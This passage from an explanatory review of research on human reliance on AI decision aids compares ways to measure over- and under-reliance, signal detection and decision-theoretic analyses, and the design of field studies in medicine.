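| Right → right → right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance | 60 | 2,848 |

The traditional view suits a hospital that wants to know how many of the AI's errors its staff failed to correct, because a missed cancer harms the patient whether or not the doctor would have missed it alone. The appropriateness view is better for finding out what the advice changed. The dominance view keeps all eight outcomes, but its labels are confusing. Its term for a mistake corrected by good advice is "beneficial over-reliance", although most researchers use "over-reliance" to mean following bad advice.

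Even within one view, results can be misleading. Hedman and colleagues used a dominance measure of automation bias. For cases where the advice was wrong, it divides the number of right answers people abandoned by the number they kept. The researchers treated only values above 1 as a sign that the AI had misled people, but the measure would be close to 0 if wrong advice had no effect. The overall value was 174 ÷ 148, or 1.2. For the most experienced doctors it was 0.9, which means they abandoned nine right answers for every ten they kept, or about 47% of the right answers they started with. Their accuracy fell by a smaller proportion, about a third, because they also changed some wrong answers to right ones.

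Researchers can use the outcomes that the appropriateness view leaves out to estimate how often people change their answers for reasons other than the advice. In the ear infection experiment, participants abandoned 284 right answers that the AI had confirmed, about 9% of such answers. The advice is unlikely to have caused most of these changes, so some participants were probably inconsistent. At the same rate, participants would have abandoned about 29 of the 322 right answers that the AI contradicted, even if they had seen no advice. The true number may be higher, because the photographs in those cases were harder.

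"Over-reliance" can also refer to at least three different rates. In the invented example, it is 85% if it means the share of wrong advice followed (17 of 20), and 75% if it means the share of right answers given up after wrong advice (9 of 12). The formula in the appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review divides those 9 answers by all 32 disagreements, which gives 28%. Readers could calculate whichever rate they need if researchers published the counts for all eight outcomes, as Hedman and colleagues did.

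### Can users tell good advice from bad?

People may reject wrong advice either because they recognise the error or because they reject most advice. Signal detection theory, a method for studying how well people distinguish a signal from noise, separates these explanations. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who oversee AI. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, used it to reanalyse ten datasets, including diagnoses of skin cancer and bowel lesions.

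The method starts from how often people switch to the AI's answer when they disagree with it. Let *H* be the share of right advice they accept and *F* the share of wrong advice they accept. Then:

- Discrimination: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- Response bias: *c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If *d′* is 0, the person accepts right and wrong advice equally often. A positive *c* means the person tends to reject advice, and a negative *c* means they tend to accept it. The user in the worked example has a *d′* of 0 and a *c* of −0.67.

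The table applies the formulas to the overall rates from four studies. Each study's participants also differed from one another, which these averages conceal.

| Study | Switched after right advice | Switched after wrong advice | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berger and colleagues, ten datasets | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Schemmer and colleagues, no explanations | 30% | 28% | 0.04 | 0.56 |
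| Schemmer and colleagues, with explanations | 39% | 31% | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Hedman and colleagues, ear infections | 51% | 54% | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Küper and colleagues, skin lesions | 10% | 14% | −0.22 | 1.17 |

When the dermatologists in the experiment by Küper and colleagues disagreed with the AI, they rejected right advice slightly more often than wrong advice, so their *d′* is negative. At least in these cases, they seemed good at rejecting wrong advice because they tended to keep their own judgment whether or not the AI was right.

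An interpretation by Schemmer and colleagues has the same problem. In their experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Those who saw no explanations had a relative self-reliance of 72%, which the researchers took as evidence that people could recognise wrong advice. But these participants also rejected 70% of the right advice that contradicted them, so the 72% mostly reflects a reluctance to switch.

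The other participants saw the words that had influenced the AI. Their relative AI reliance was 9 percentage points higher, and their relative self-reliance was not significantly lower. Schemmer and colleagues concluded that explanations had not simply made people follow more advice. The gap between the two switching rates did widen, from about 1.5 to 8 points, but each rate had a standard error of about 3 points, so chance could easily explain the change.

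Later studies give further reason to check responses to both right and wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the higher score is not evidence that people became better at telling the two apart. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found higher relative AI reliance when explanations included examples than when they only listed influential features, but lower relative self-reliance with examples than with no explanation. We would expect this if examples mainly made people more willing to follow advice.

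The distinction matters because the two problems have different remedies. In one of the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, the AI was 87% accurate at identifying fake hotel reviews, while people were 51% accurate. Those people would have done much better by following the AI more often. In another dataset, people were 88% accurate at judging whether book reviews were positive, and the AI was 84% accurate. These people would have needed to get better at recognising the AI's errors, because following it more often would not have helped much.

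Berger and colleagues also tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides, so nobody has to evaluate advice. In simulations based on people's recorded answers, the procedure was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. But when the AI was wrong, it was about 12 points less accurate than giving advice, so it would be a poor choice where the AI's errors are especially dangerous.

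### What does poor reliance cost?

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose a way to calculate how many decisions a user would have got right by handling advice better, which *d′* does not show. They object to judging reliance only by whether the advice turned out to be right. A doctor who follows an AI that has a 95% chance of being right has made a sensible decision, even when the AI turns out to be wrong.

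The usual definition can also lead to contradictory conclusions. The user in the worked example got 78 answers right, fewer than the AI's 80, which suggests that the user should have followed the AI more. But when they disagreed, the user wrongly followed the AI 9 times and wrongly rejected it 5 times, which suggests that the user should have followed it less.

Guo and colleagues compare the user with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the user's first answer and the AI's advice, and chooses between the two answers. For the worked example, suppose the ideal decision-maker can always tell which answer is right.

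| Decision-maker | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Always follows whichever is better on average (here the AI) | 80 |
| Always chooses the right answer when the user and AI disagree | 92 |
| Follows the AI as often as the user did (24 of 32 disagreements) but chooses the best cases | 88 |
| The actual user | 78 |

An ideal decision-maker could get at most 92 cases right, because the user and the AI were both wrong in 8. The user followed the AI in 24 disagreements, but the AI was right in only 20, so the user lost at least 4 right answers. Guo and colleagues call this reliance loss. The other 10 lost answers are discrimination loss, because the user followed the AI in the wrong cases. They divide each loss by the largest possible gain from combining the user's and the AI's answers, which here is 12 (92 − 80).

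The same behaviour can be over-reliance or under-reliance, depending on whether the AI's errors were detectable. Suppose instead that nothing in the cases indicates whether the AI or the user is right. The best strategy would then be to follow the AI every time, which would give 80 right answers. The user, who followed it in only 75% of disagreements, would now be under-relying and would get 2 fewer answers right as a result, but would have no discrimination loss.

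Researchers rarely know how detectable the AI's errors were. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate two estimates of how well an ideal decision-maker could do: a generous one, which assumes that the decision-maker can learn everything from the data, and a cautious one, which groups similar cases together. They reanalysed three earlier experiments with the generous method and report that the cautious method supported their conclusions.

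One of these experiments used questions from a law school admission test. The original researchers had suggested that explanations failed to improve results because people over-relied on the AI. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI too often but found that this only slightly worsened their results. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so telling people to trust the AI less would not have helped much. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their answers, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together.

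Unlike the simple rates, the method can also give errors different weights. For example, a hospital could count a missed cancer as ten times as bad as an unnecessary scan. However, the method assumes that the user chooses between two answers, so it doesn't yet cover a doctor who settles on a dose halfway between their own and the AI's.

### Deciding first can change the result

The two-step protocol requires people to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's output, which they might not do at work. As described earlier, veterinary radiologists who recorded their own diagnoses first were somewhat less likely to report what the AI had flagged. If this is typical, two-step experiments underestimate over-reliance and overestimate under-reliance in workplaces where the AI's output is on screen from the start.

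Similar effects occur outside medicine. In *First Impressions* (2026), a study of consumer reviews, an AI summary often changed no opinions among people who had already read the reviews. People agreed with the summary more when they saw it first. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Those who made a prediction before seeing the AI's advice relied on it at closer to the ideal rate, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it.

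Recording people's confidence in their first answer helps to interpret how often they switch to the AI's. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 disagreements between an AI and 27 participants. The odds of adopting the AI's answer were 42% lower for each additional unit of confidence in the first answer. Participants who rarely switch may therefore be sure of their own answers rather than distrustful of the AI.

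Researchers can avoid the immediate commitment by leaving time between the two answers. In one dataset that Berger and colleagues used, 21 endoscopists diagnosed 504 bowel lesions from video clips, then diagnosed them again with AI advice at least two weeks later. The delay makes people less likely to defend an earlier answer but gives them more time to change their minds for unrelated reasons.

Researchers can also compare people who receive advice with a separate group who don't. Suppose 40% of the unaided group disagree with the AI about a case, and 28% of the advised group do. The advice has apparently persuaded 12 of every 40 people who would have disagreed, or 30%. Berger and colleagues used this method for datasets that lacked each person's first answer. It measures only the net change, so people who move away from the AI's answer cancel out some of those who move towards it. Chance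 differences between the groups can also produce impossible rates, such as a negative share of people persuaded. Berger and colleagues set these to zero, which makes the estimates rougher than a direct count.

These methods usually force people to choose an answer, so they can miss changes in how often people decline to give one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that, when no money was at stake, participants declined to answer in 35% of cases without AI advice but only 1% with it. Paying participants for accuracy raised the rate with advice only to 7%. A doctor who is unsure can order a test or ask a colleague, so an aid that removes the doctor's doubt may cause harm that relative self-reliance doesn't measure.

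### Would the same rates hold at work?

Planted errors distort some measures more than others. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that was 86% accurate, but they selected the reviews so that it was right on only half of them. The accuracy of participants who were given no explanations fell from 55.5% to 53.9% after they saw the AI's advice. If the AI had been right at its normal rate, the advice would have raised their accuracy by about 9 percentage points, assuming they switched answers at the same rates and were equally good at the remaining reviews.

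The change in accuracy measured in an experiment is therefore a poor guide to an aid with a different error rate. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are easier to apply to such an aid, because each covers only one kind of advice, correct or incorrect. But people may behave differently when errors are rare, and the earlier evidence suggests they often catch a smaller share of them.

Researchers can sometimes study reliance using an AI's real errors instead of planting them. Rainey and colleagues chose 21 X-ray examinations at random and used the output of a real AI that had performed well on its original test images but poorly on these more realistic ones. However, each participant saw only three examinations, far too few to measure one person's reliance.

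The choice of participants is a larger problem. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had novice participants, mostly recruited online. The studies averaged about 309 participants, but even a large sample of laypeople is a poor guide to professionals, who know more, bear responsibility for the outcome and may work with the same aid for years. Seven studies used simulated AI, and most measured only single interactions. Thirteen reported an over-reliance rate, but only eight reported an under-reliance rate.

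### What should a field study record?

A field study would follow professionals as they use a real aid on real cases. The table lists what it would need to record.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The user's own answer and confidence before seeing the advice, in a random sample of cases | Shows what the advice changed, and whether asking for an answer first alters the final decision |
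| The exact advice, the version of the AI and the time the advice appeared | Links each decision to what the user saw |
| Cases where the AI gave no alert | Needed to count omission errors |
| Whether the user opened the evidence or the explanation | Helps distinguish checking from simple acceptance |
| The final decision, including partial changes, extra tests and requests for a second opinion | Avoids treating every decision as acceptance or rejection |
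| Workload and the user's experience with the aid | Shows when reliance changes |
| The correct answer and what happened to the patient or flight | Needed to tell good reliance from bad, and minor errors from serious ones |

Studies need to record people's use of the underlying evidence separately from their use of the AI's explanations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who made more use of the explanations tended to report relying on the AI more, while those who used the evidence reported relying on it less.

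For decisions such as a drug dose, researchers can measure partial changes with the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)

If a doctor plans to give 10 mg, the AI recommends 20 mg and the doctor gives 16 mg, the weight is 0.6 because the doctor moved six-tenths of the way to the AI's recommendation. The weight doesn't measure whether 16 mg was the right dose.

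The correct answer is the hardest item to obtain. Hospitals tend to investigate disagreements, but in the worked example the user had also made eight of the AI's 20 errors, so reviewing disagreements alone would find only the other 12. Independent specialists would therefore also have to check a random sample of the cases where the user and the AI agreed, without seeing either answer.

The study would also have to be large. Suppose the AI is wrong in 4% of cases and the user's first answer is right in 60% of those. Only 24 of every 1,000 cases would count towards relative self-reliance. If the true rate is about 50%, 24 cases would give a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 16,000 cases with a recorded first answer and a reliable final diagnosis, and more if a few users supplied most of them. The Swedish breast screening trial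 included over 100,000 women, so a screening programme could collect that many cases, but a single intensive care unit would have to pool its data with many other units.
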